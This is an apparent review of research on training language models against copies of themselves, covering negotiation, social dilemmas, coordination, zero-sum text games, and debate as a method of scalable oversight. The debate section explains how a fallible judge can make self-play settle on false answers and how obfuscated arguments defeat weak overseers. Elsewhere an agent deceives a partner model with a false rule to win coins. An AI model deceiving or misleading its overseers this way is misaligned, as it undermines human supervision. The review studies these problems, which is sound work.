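A model's language can drift even when it trains alone. Developers often train models to write out their reasoning before answering, and reward only the answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that this training allows the reasoning to move arbitrarily far from human language, whereas supervised training on example texts sets a finite limit on the drift.

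They then trained three small models on maths problems, with five runs of each type of training per model. Other models had to guess the final answer from part of the trained models' reasoning, without seeing the question. For the Llama and Gemma models, these guesses were less accurate after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. There was almost no difference for the Qwen model, which could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering.

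For Llama and Gemma, models from separate reinforcement-learning runs also had more trouble following one another's reasoning than models from separate supervised runs did. The reinforcement-learning runs seem to have diverged, as Hanabi agents do when they form different conventions. The evidence comes only from one dataset and models with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn, and they suggest that keeping a model's reasoning readable may reduce its performance. The proof gives only weak support for that suggestion. They measure drift in the reasoning and answer together, so a model that always gives the best answer counts as infinitely far from people, who sometimes give other answers, even if the model reasons in plain English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a change in the answers alone can produce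 the result.

### Self-play that helped with people

Liao and colleagues got much better results with people than earlier work on drift would suggest. They trained GPT-3.5 on its own above-average dialogues, a method known as filtered behavioural cloning. Their main experiments used no human dialogues and no KL penalty. Workers recruited online then played 1,175 games with the models.

| Version and partner | Score before | Score after | Deals before (percent) | Deals after (percent) |
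|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-sum, with a copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 96.4 |
| General-sum, with people | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3 | 76.5 |
| Cooperative, with a copy | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 91.0 |
| Cooperative, with people | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7 | 64.0 |

Training raised scores 14- to 17-fold when the model played with a copy of itself and 2.5- to 6-fold when it played with people. The gains were this large mainly because the untrained model was very weak. It often invented items or made proposals that contradicted what it had just agreed to. In the cooperative version, 22 percent of its games ended early after five invalid messages in a row. GPT-4 scored 4.3 and 8.8 in the two versions without this training.

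Most of the improvement came from reaching more deals. In the general-sum version, the average score divided by the share of games that ended in a deal was about 6 points both before and after training, whether the model played with a copy of itself or with people. Among completed games with people, scores did not rise from one round to the next. Even after training, only 49 percent of general-sum games and 38 percent of cooperative games with people ended in a division that left no way to help one player without hurting the other.

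The gains also stopped early. In the cooperative version, scores with people peaked at 11.6 and began to fall before the tenth round. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 300 human negotiations, which raised its score with people in the general-sum version from 0.7 to 4.8. Two rounds of self-play then raised the score to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5. Training on a small set of examples therefore produced most of the improvement that the untrained model had gained from self-play.

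The pretrained model could already write English and sometimes reached a deal without further training, so the filter could pick out dialogues in which it had followed the rules. Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B scored above zero too rarely to improve even in the first round. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for harmful drift, or that better language models are less prone to it. They also suggest that a model trained on the writing of many people may behave more like a population of partners than like a single agent.

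### A private code in the competitive version

Self-play failed in the zero-sum version, where each player's reward is the value of their own items minus the value of their partner's. The copies learned to reach deals with each other, but the trained models did no better against GPT-4. In early tests with people, the models failed to reach a deal in about 95 percent of games.

Players are supposed to write down the items they will take themselves, but the model had learned to write down the other player's items. Suppose Ann and Ben agree that Ann will take three books and Ben will take two hats and a ball. If both make this mistake, Ann claims the hats and the ball, Ben claims the books, and the claims still add up to the full collection. If only Ann makes it, both claim the hats and the ball, and there is no deal.

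Liao and colleagues attribute the failure to a shortage of successful games. So few games had a positive score that the researchers also trained on deals worth zero, and an odd strategy in a handful of games could then spread. The minimax guarantee does not help either, since a player can be unbeatable without negotiating. A player who claims every item can never score below zero, because either the claims conflict and both players get nothing, or the partner has claimed nothing.

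### Reinforcement learning in social dilemmas

A model trained with copies of itself can still write fluent English but become a bad partner. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families this way in three games where selfish play earns a player more reward in the short run but leaves both players worse off. One was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the game's name hidden and the actions called A and B. Each agent maximized its own reward, and the models ended up playing greedily in all three games.

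The game Trust-and-Split shows how this happens. Each round, both players get a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other player values each at 1. Each player sends one message, then both state how many coins they want. If the demands total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to each player's demand.

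The trained models told each other the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins. When both players demand everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If all the coins went to the player who values them more, the payoffs would be 100 and 0, an average of 50. Over many rounds, both players would earn more if whoever had the losing hand conceded the coins, but in any single round that player earns 5 instead of 0 by demanding everything.

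Training each agent to maximize the pair's total payoff produces cooperation, but greedy agents can then exploit it. Piche and colleagues instead adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than expected. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage $A^1_t$. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

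$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k,$$

where $A^2_t$ is the other player's advantage, $\gamma$ discounts results from further back, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the new term. If the agent has recently done better than expected, the sum is positive and training favours actions that help the other player. If the agent has done badly, the sum is negative and training favours actions that hurt the other player. The agent learns to return both cooperation and greed.

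These are average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split:

| Agent and partner | Agent | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Total-payoff with total-payoff | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Total-payoff with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with total-payoff | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Larger models can still be exploited. An agent trained against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort learned to claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. When Piche and colleagues instead trained an agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate.

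The remedy is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and the successful results all come from Qwen 2.5 models. Olmo3 7B, trained on Trust-and-Split with the same settings, began producing malformed output in all three runs. The method also requires the other player's payoffs during training, though not afterwards.

### Can untrained copies coordinate?

Two copies of a model might coordinate without training together, since each could predict the other's choice from its own. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with thirteen models. Each model played each game once, without communication, and its only information about the other players was that they were running the same model. Play was scored on a scale where 0 matches the payoff in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium and 1 is the best possible joint payoff.

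Gemini 3.5 Flash got the maximum score in five of seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four. Players that reason identically can easily match each other's actions but have trouble taking different roles. Open-weight models did well in some games where the players had to choose the same action, but several scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different ones.

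"Beating Nash" is less impressive in some of these games because players can do it by selecting a better Nash equilibrium than the baseline. In one example, the players earn 3 and 2 in the equilibrium where both choose A, compared with 1.2 each in the baseline equilibrium, where they choose at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies that cooperate earn more than they would in any equilibrium. GPT-5.6 Luna was less successful there, with scores of 0.47 to 0.60 in that game and two others.

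Sinishaw and colleagues also tested games between teams of two or three agents. With two actions to choose from, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B usually beat the baseline, while most other models fell below it in several types of game. With three actions, nearly every model fell below the baseline in nearly every type of game. These tests included only open-weight models because the two strongest models cost too much to run, so we don't know whether those two would lose their advantage in larger teams.

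### Each model's "natural" code

Coordination is harder when one player has information that the other needs. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on nine small cooperative games. In one of them, Cat and Dog, Alice knows which animal it is and can either signal it to Bob with a light or show it to him for a guaranteed 5 points. The models were told that their partners might be independently developed and that they should aim for a high score with them. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast still failed often in seven of the nine games, even when paired with another instance of the same model.

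In Cat and Dog, pairs of different models scored well below the safe payoff of 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that turning the light on usually stands for the first option, the cat. It acknowledged that no code was better than another, but chose one anyway to avoid paying 5. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, said a light meant a dog and called this "the natural convention".

A model's signaling code may not even be consistent between its own instances. GPT-5.2 showed Bob the animal about 75 percent of the time when playing Alice. When the researchers told it that Bob was an identical copy, it did so only about 5 percent of the time, and it turned the light on for both animals, so Bob could not tell from the light which animal it was.

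More capable models did not reliably do better. Qwen3-14B chose the safe option, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of the animal. With more reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the safe option more often, but some smaller models did worse. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option far less often than GPT-5.2.

The models could use the meanings of words to coordinate, which ordinary self-play agents cannot do. In a hint-and-guess game that relied on these meanings, the models did about as well as people. But words can also lead models to conflicting codes. Some models wrote programs that put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", and so matched "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" as 0 and matched it with "cat". A German description would reverse the animals' alphabetical order, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

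### A shared text of principles

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text of general principles for coordination, called a coordination-friendly definition, and include it in their models' prompts. Under their first version, a model should avoid any signalling code it could replace with an equivalent one, and any division of roles it could reverse. This expresses the idea behind other-play in words, so nobody has to list the game's symmetries.

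With this text, the models consistently took the safe 5 points in Cat and Dog. It also reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It had little effect on models that wrote a complete program to play the game, except in Cat and Dog and one other game. The researchers also had a language model repeatedly revise the text based on results in two games. The final version was about two-thirds shorter and worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast. It includes an instruction to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have.

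Both texts can make agents too cautious. Agents using the first version kept choosing the safe option even in games that gave them time to settle on a code. Off-belief learning would have the same problem, because it treats a partner's past moves as random even after the two players have begun to understand each other.

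## Language games whose rules decide the winner

Two copies of a model have little reason to coordinate if one can win only when the other loses. Some researchers have therefore trained language models on two-player text games of this kind, in which a program determines the winner. The minimax theorem applies to these games. Training on them requires no records of human games and, unlike training on debates, no judge.

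These researchers are mostly interested in the games because they hope that practising them will make a model better at mathematics and other reasoning. That hope depends on two separate claims, that self-play makes the model strong at the game and that the skill carries over to other tasks. The minimax theorem has no bearing on whether the skill carries over.

### SPIRAL's training loop

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a trading game called Simple Negotiation. Kuhn poker is played with only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip, receives one card and may bet one more chip. If one player bets, the other must match the bet or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

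Each round of training has four steps:

1. Play. One model controls both players, and a prompt tells it which player it is. On each turn it reads the state of the game, writes out its reasoning and gives a move.
2. Score. When the game ends, the program gives the winner +1 and the loser −1, or 0 to both for a draw.
3. Compare. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, which is the average reward that the model has recently earned in that game and role.
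4. Update. If the result is positive, everything the model wrote in that role becomes more likely, including its reasoning. If the result is negative, it becomes less likely.

The main runs lasted 400 rounds. They had no KL penalty to keep the model's language close to the original.

### Why each role has its own baseline

Liu and colleagues call the third step role-conditioned advantage estimation (RAE). For game $G$ and role $p$, it computes

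$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow 0.95\, b_{G,p} + 0.05\, R_p, \qquad A_p = R_p - b_{G,p},$$

where $R_p$ is the reward, $b_{G,p}$ is the baseline and $A_p$ is the advantage used in the update.

By the end of training, the first player was winning 62.4 percent of self-play games. If the rest were losses, its average reward was 0.624 − 0.376, or about 0.25, and the second player's was about −0.25. With each role's average as its baseline, a win has an advantage of 0.75 for the first player and 1.25 for the second, who had the harder task. A single baseline for both roles would stay near zero because their rewards cancel out, so the updates would not separate the benefit of moving first from skill.

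In theory, the baseline changes only how much the updates vary from game to game, not their average direction. Without it, training failed. Somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and it began to answer with just a move, such as "bet". Its average score on mathematics benchmarks fell from 35 to 12 percent. Liu and colleagues blame the noisy updates, which fluctuated wildly in size before falling almost to zero. As in Sullivan and Koller's experiments, the reward does not directly encourage the model to keep reasoning.

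### The reported gains

The table gives average scores, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks and two general ones after different kinds of training. All results are for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model not trained to follow instructions.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Kuhn poker against a fixed Mistral model | 29.6 |
| Kuhn poker against a fixed Gemini model | 33.4 |
| Imitating a larger model's Kuhn poker games | 37.4 |
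| Kuhn poker self-play | 43.4 |
| Imitating a larger model in all three games | 39.7 |
| Self-play in all three games | 44.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems | 46.0 |
| Mathematics problems, then self-play in all three games | 47.9 |

Training on Kuhn poker alone, a game with three cards, raised the mathematics average from 32.4 to 42.0 and the general average from 38.9 to 47.4. When Liu and colleagues repeated the three-game training with three random seeds, the average stayed at 44.5, with a spread of 0.5 points.

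### When every game ends the same way

Self-play can stop teaching a model anything if the games become too predictable. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Impasse*, found this when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the trading game with earlier self-play methods. The games grew longer and the average reward rose, but because the game is zero-sum, the reward could rise only because the players incurred fewer penalties for badly formatted moves. The model's win rate against a fixed Gemini model eventually fell.

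The outcomes had become almost uniform, which left the model with almost nothing to learn from. If one role always wins, its baseline approaches 1 and the advantage of another win approaches zero. The same happens if every game is a draw, because the reward and the baseline are then both zero.

Their remedy, Dual-Scale Evolutionary Policy Training (DEPT), keeps a fast baseline that follows recent games and a slow one that averages over more of them. If the two agree, the results have stopped changing. DEPT combines this with the entropy $H$ of the outcomes, scaled so that 0 means every game ends the same way and 1 means that wins, losses and draws are equally common:

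$$\lambda = \left(1 - \tanh|b_{\text{fast}} - b_{\text{slow}}|\right)\sqrt{1 - H}.$$

As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, DEPT replaces the slow baseline with the highest value the fast baseline has ever reached, for games with the most common outcome, or the lowest, for all other games. Suppose 90 percent of games are draws, with wins and losses equally common, and the baselines have settled at zero after ranging from −0.5 to 0.5. Then $\lambda$ is about 0.8, and the advantages are:

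| Outcome | Ordinary role baseline | DEPT |
|---|---|---|
| Draw | 0 | −0.4 |
| Win | +1 | +1.4 |
| Loss | −1 | −0.6 |

The 4-billion-parameter model trained with DEPT had an average win rate of 32.4 percent against three commercial models in the trading game, compared with 16.8 percent when trained with SPIRAL's method. In Don't Say It, where each player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word, the win rates were 56.7 and 45.9 percent.

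But DEPT also changes what the model learns to do. In the example, the two players' advantages add up to −0.8 after a draw and +0.8 after a decisive game, so the copies share an interest in avoiding draws and are no longer strictly opposed. In tic-tac-toe, where perfect play always leads to a draw, DEPT could push a perfect player into making mistakes. Wang and colleagues designed DEPT for open-ended conversations, in which a model is unlikely to have found perfect play.

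### Generating more games

Three games may be too few to teach general skills. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model GPT-5 to write new ones from three templates based on SPIRAL's games. Each template has fixed code that assigns rewards and controls what each player can see. GPT-5 fills in the rest, such as how a move changes the board or which hand wins. In one grid game, a player who completes a line loses. In one betting game, the hand whose total is closest to a target without exceeding it wins.

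A mistake in this code could teach a model to play the wrong game. GameSmith therefore replays each game under various tests, then has a second model write its own program from the same description. If the two programs ever produce different results, GameSmith rejects the game. To test these checks, Li and colleagues planted 30 bugs in the three original games, and the checks caught them all. When a bug swapped the winner and the loser, only the comparison with the second program revealed it.

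Of 80 proposed games, GameSmith admitted 26. With the original three and changes to rules, sizes and wording, this made 336 variants. SPIRAL keeps a separate baseline for each variant and role, which is unreliable when each variant comes up only a few times. GameSmith instead uses an estimator called CRAB, whose baseline is

$$b = \frac{K\bar{y} + \kappa m}{K + \kappa}.$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average reward in $K$ other recent plays of the same game in the same role, $m$ is a prediction based on results from all the games, and $\kappa$ sets the prediction's weight. With $K = \kappa = 4$, an average of 0.5 and a prediction of 0.1 give a baseline of 0.3. CRAB also subtracts half of the estimated value of the current position, so a move gets less credit for a win that was already likely.

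Before starting their own self-play, the models learned to imitate Qwen3-32B, a larger model, playing these games against itself. The table gives average scores, in percent, on 13 reasoning benchmarks. The third column shows models that imitated the same teacher on ordinary logic, spatial and mathematics problems instead of games.

| Model | Untrained | Imitation, other problems | Imitation, games | Then self-play with RAE | Then self-play with CRAB |
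|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 72.0 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 47.3 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model. Self-play with CRAB added 0.3 to 2.8 points. Increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23, while holding the number of recorded games constant, also raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score after imitation from 59.1 to 63.5.

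### What happens to bargaining

Giving a negotiation a winner removes the players' shared interest in a good deal from the objective. In GameSmith's trading games, players value goods differently, and the winner is the player whose inventory grows more in value. Suppose Ann can trade wheat for Ben's wood, which would raise the value of her goods by 3 and his by 5. In ordinary bargaining, both should accept. Under GameSmith's rule, Ann loses if the game ends after this trade, so she should refuse it unless she expects to make up the difference later.

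In the zero-sum game that Liao and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5, a player can avoid losing by refusing every offer, because both inventories then stay unchanged and the game is a draw. Since either player can force a draw this way, the value of the game is zero and refusing every trade is a minimax policy.

Li and colleagues report that draws were rare in their games, so their models had not settled on refusing to trade. The models had started by imitating a teacher that did trade. GameSmith also checks that simple bots average at least one trade every two games, but those bots try to maximize their own inventories. The check shows that worthwhile deals exist, whereas the training reward depends on which player gains more from them.

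A model trained under GameSmith's rule gets no reward for a deal that helps both players equally. This matters if the goal is a model that can bargain with people, because Liao and colleagues' general-sum model improved with people mainly by reaching more deals.

### Does self-play make the models strong at the games?

After training on all three games, SPIRAL's 4-billion-parameter model won 59.5 percent of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged over those three and three unfamiliar ones, up from 18.7 percent before training. But the untrained model did worse than random play at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, and an instruction-tuned model in the same comparison won 57.6 percent. Much of the improvement could therefore come from learning to follow instructions and make legal moves.

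The model learned more than the exact games it practised. It won 50.1 percent of games in a five-card version of Kuhn poker, while a model that had imitated a larger one won 28.6 percent. However, Liu and colleagues report win rates but not exploitability, which can be calculated exactly for a game as small as Kuhn poker, so we do not know how close the model came to the unbeatable policy.

### Does the skill transfer?

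A model can improve at a game without improving at other tasks. Liu and colleagues trained a model against a fixed Gemini opponent, and its win rate against that opponent rose from 0 to 62.5 percent. But the model trained this way on Kuhn poker scored no better on the reasoning benchmarks than before.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared training methods on Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained a separate model on each of three games: Don't Say It, the trading game and a game about dividing two dollars. GRPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method that compares games within a group, and SPAG is an earlier method that learns from recorded games. These are averages over the three games, in percent:

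| Method | Win rate | Reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 31.1 |
| SPAG | 22.8 | 35.1 |
| GRPO | 29.7 | 30.4 |
| SPIRAL | 30.1 | 34.7 |
| DEPT | 41.1 | 38.7 |

GRPO and SPIRAL produced almost equally strong players, but only the SPIRAL players improved at reasoning. This difference did not hold for the 8-billion-parameter model, where both methods improved reasoning.

This experiment is also a partial check on SPIRAL's results. SPIRAL's method gained 3.7 points here, compared with 10.5 in the original three-game experiment and 6.0 to 9.4 when Liu and colleagues trained on one game at a time. The smaller gain does not refute the original result, because the games and test settings differed, but it suggests that the size of the gain depends heavily on the choice of games and settings.

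Liu and colleagues offer more direct evidence of transfer. They used GPT-4.1 to look for the same habits of reasoning in a model's poker games and mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72 percent of the games examined and 71 percent of the solutions. But similar rates do not show that the model learned the habit from poker. A better test would compare its mathematics solutions with those of a model given the same amount of training on something else.

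For the imitation stage, Li and colleagues compared training on a stronger model's reasoning about games with training on the same amount of its reasoning about other problems. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 17.0 points from games and 15.3 from the other problems. Games were better by 1.7 to 3.3 points for three of the four models and worse by 5.8 points for Mistral-Nemo. Imitating a stronger model's reasoning therefore seems to matter more than whether that reasoning is about games.

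The closest comparison for self-play itself comes from SPIRAL, where training on mathematics problems raised the average score by 12.0 points and self-play raised it by 10.5, but doing both raised it by only 13.9. The two kinds of training may largely bring out the same abilities, which the base model already had but rarely used. SPIRAL's smaller gains on models with more prior training, such as 2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fit this explanation. They could also mean that better models are harder to improve, though Llama's average was only 23.9 percent before the training.

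A stronger test of self-play would start with two copies of GameSmith's model after the imitation stage. One would train through self-play and the other through the same amount of reinforcement learning on non-game problems with checkable answers. If the first copy improved more on unfamiliar tasks across several random seeds, the extra improvement would more likely come from playing against an opponent than from additional practice at reasoning.

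## Debate, where a judge decides who won

The language games above need a program that can determine the winner, but most questions people care about have no such program. Debate puts a judge in its place. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The basic game has four steps:

1. Two copies of a model see a question, and each gives an answer.
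2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A judge reads the debate and picks the winner.
4. The winner receives +1 and the loser −1, and training adjusts the model accordingly.

After training, the model can simply answer questions without holding a debate.

If the judge stays the same throughout training, debate is a two-player zero-sum game and the minimax theorem applies. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) argues from this that debaters can reach a Nash equilibrium by minimizing regret. Irving and colleagues describe Go as a kind of debate in which one player proposes a move, the other answers with a countermove, and a novice can count the score at the end. But the rules of Go define what winning means, whereas a debate judge can be wrong about which answer is true. The theorem applies only to winning the judge's decision, not to whether the winning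 answer is true.

### What self-play learns from a fallible judge

Suppose a question has one true answer and one false answer. When both sides make their best case, the judge picks the false answer 60 percent of the time. A debater who argues for it against an honest opponent therefore earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If both debaters give the same answer, each wins half the time and earns 0. The first debater's average payoffs are:

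| First debater | Opponent gives the true answer | Opponent gives the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the true answer | 0 | −0.2 |
| Gives the false answer | +0.2 | 0 |

Giving the false answer is better whatever the opponent does, so the only equilibrium is for both debaters to give it. Self-play that reaches this equilibrium produces a model that always gives the false answer. Each copy wins half its debates, just as two honest copies would, so the win rate does not reveal the problem. More training doesn't help, because the model already plays the best strategy for the game.

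The size of the judge's bias hardly matters here, because the model would always give whichever answer won more often, true or false, even if it won only 51 percent of the time. A very unreliable judge could therefore train an honest model, as long as the best true argument has a slight advantage on every question.

Many experiments assign the debaters opposite answers and measure how often the judge picks the true one. In this example, the judge's accuracy would be 40 percent. An average above 50 percent is encouraging, but the false answer may still have the advantage on particular questions.

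### Why the truth might have the advantage

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, Alice and Bob debate where somebody should go on holiday, with Alice suggesting Alaska and Bob suggesting Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought about passports, but can assess Bob's reply. The debate does not have to cover everything about both places, because each debater should already have chosen the strongest available reply.

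A counting problem shows how debate can work with a judge who knows very little. Suppose Alice claims there are seven prime numbers between 1 and 16, when there are six.

1. Alice must divide her total between the two halves of the range. She claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16.
2. Bob knows that the second half contains only 11 and 13, so he challenges it. Alice claims two primes from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16.
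3. Bob challenges the range from 9 to 12. Alice claims one prime in 9 and 10, and one in 11 and 12.
4. Bob challenges the first pair, and Alice has to claim that 9 is prime. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and Alice loses.

If Alice's total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, so Bob always has something to challenge. If her total and all her counts are true, she always wins. The judge only adds counts and tests a single number for primality, and a range of about a billion numbers would need to be halved only 30 times.

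Irving and colleagues generalize this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. Their ideal judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With one speaker, such a judge can check any answer that has a short proof, just as anyone can check a completed sudoku. A second speaker lets the judge settle whether a claim survives every possible objection. Each further turn allows another layer of objection and reply.

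If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate can provably solve every problem in PSPACE, in the sense that each problem has a polynomial-time judge under which optimal debaters give the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs an exponential number of steps. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

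This result requires a judge who never misapplies the procedure and debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and treat the claim about lying as something to test in each setting. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) criticizes the original proposal for mentioning that the game is zero-sum without analysing how debaters would behave in it.

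### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debaters with limited computing power may be unable to refute a lie even when they recognize it. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong, and even she doesn't know which. Bob may have good reason to reject the conclusion, but if he challenges a step at random, he has a one in a thousand chance of finding the mistake. To the judge, the argument looks like a long but valid one.

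One reply is *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), which presents games where the debater with the true answer can win using limited computation. As Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) explain in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a dishonest opponent gains no advantage even from using exponentially more computation. For instance, if the debate is about the result of a fixed million-step calculation, Alice can write out every step. If she makes a mistake, Bob can find it by running the same calculation, then ask the judge to check only that step.

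Debate assumes that some procedure leads to the right answer, that the honest debater can carry it out, and that the judge can check its individual steps. A tax calculation might meet these conditions. Nobody has such a procedure for deciding whether a research plan is promising, and a debater who has reached a correct view by intuition may be unable to supply one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 for cases where the honest debater cannot find the flaw. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a claim whose probability is wrong, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, Bob could give each of Alice's 1,000 steps a probability of 99.9 percent. If the steps are independent, the probability that all are true is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent, so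 her argument no longer establishes the conclusion. Alice can't show that Bob's probability for any particular step is too high or too low, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

The proof assumes stability, meaning roughly that small errors in these probabilities do not change the conclusion. An honest argument with 1,000 essential steps may not meet this assumption. If Bob should have given each step a probability of 99.99 percent, the probability that they are all true would be about 90 percent, so a tiny error at each step changes the verdict. The method therefore requires true answers to have arguments that do not depend on such small differences in probability.

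### Debates in which the judge can check quotations

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits, with a classifier as the judge. Debaters revealed a few pixels and could not lie about them. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when it saw six pixels.

Later experiments applied the same idea to text. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave debaters a science-fiction story and a question with two possible answers. The judge could not read the story, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations really came from it. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The table shows the judges' accuracy in percent:

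| Help for the judge | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 48 |
| Consultancy | 78 | 54 |
| Debate | 88 | 76 |

Khan and colleagues did not train the debaters. To imitate some of the effects of training, they generated up to 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. With language-model judges, more persuasive debaters made the verdicts more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. They warn that these results depend on checked quotations, because without them the debater with the false answer could invent a different story.

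Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, then trained the debaters, using a small model, Llama3-8B, on the same kind of reading task. The model debated a copy of itself, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on earlier verdicts, mostly to make its stated confidence more reliable. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches. The program continued the debate from both, and training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. A KL penalty kept the model close to its starting policy.

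Training raised the model's estimated win rate against its other versions from 31 to 67 percent. The judge's accuracy in debates between two copies rose by 4 percentage points on 433 test questions, although neither debater received a reward for accuracy. The trained debaters also quoted almost twice as many words from the story. Training consultants to persuade the same judge made them more convincing but did not improve the judge's accuracy.

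The comparison with better forms of consultancy suggests why debate helped. These are average accuracies over all stages of training:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68 |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72 |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75 |
| Debate | 77 |

Most of the benefit came from hearing the case for both answers. Replying to the opponent added little, and debates with one speech each were as accurate as longer ones. This only weakly supports Irving and colleagues' theory, in which debaters win by refuting lies. Training against an opponent still seems to have made the arguments more generally useful. Debaters who did well with the trained judge also did well with GPT-4o, which they had not trained with, while the consultants' success carried over much less reliably.

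### Debates in which nothing is hidden

A judge who cannot read the story can learn a lot from debaters who quote it. When the task is to supervise a more capable model, however, the judge can often see all the evidence but may not understand it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested both situations on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using Gemini 1.5 Pro for the debaters.

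Debate beat consultancy throughout. When the text was hidden from the judge, debate also beat letting the judge guess, except with the weakest judge. Judges who could read the text did best. On tasks with no hidden text, such as mathematics and logic, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 improved slightly as a judge, another judge showed no clear change, and the weakest did worse. Consultancy is also easy to beat when half the consultants have to defend a wrong answer.

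Newer models have done better on such tasks under some conditions. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues had one model solve programming or visual logic problems while a second copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments. In their version of consultancy, the model defended the solution it had chosen, with no critic. They measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

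| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

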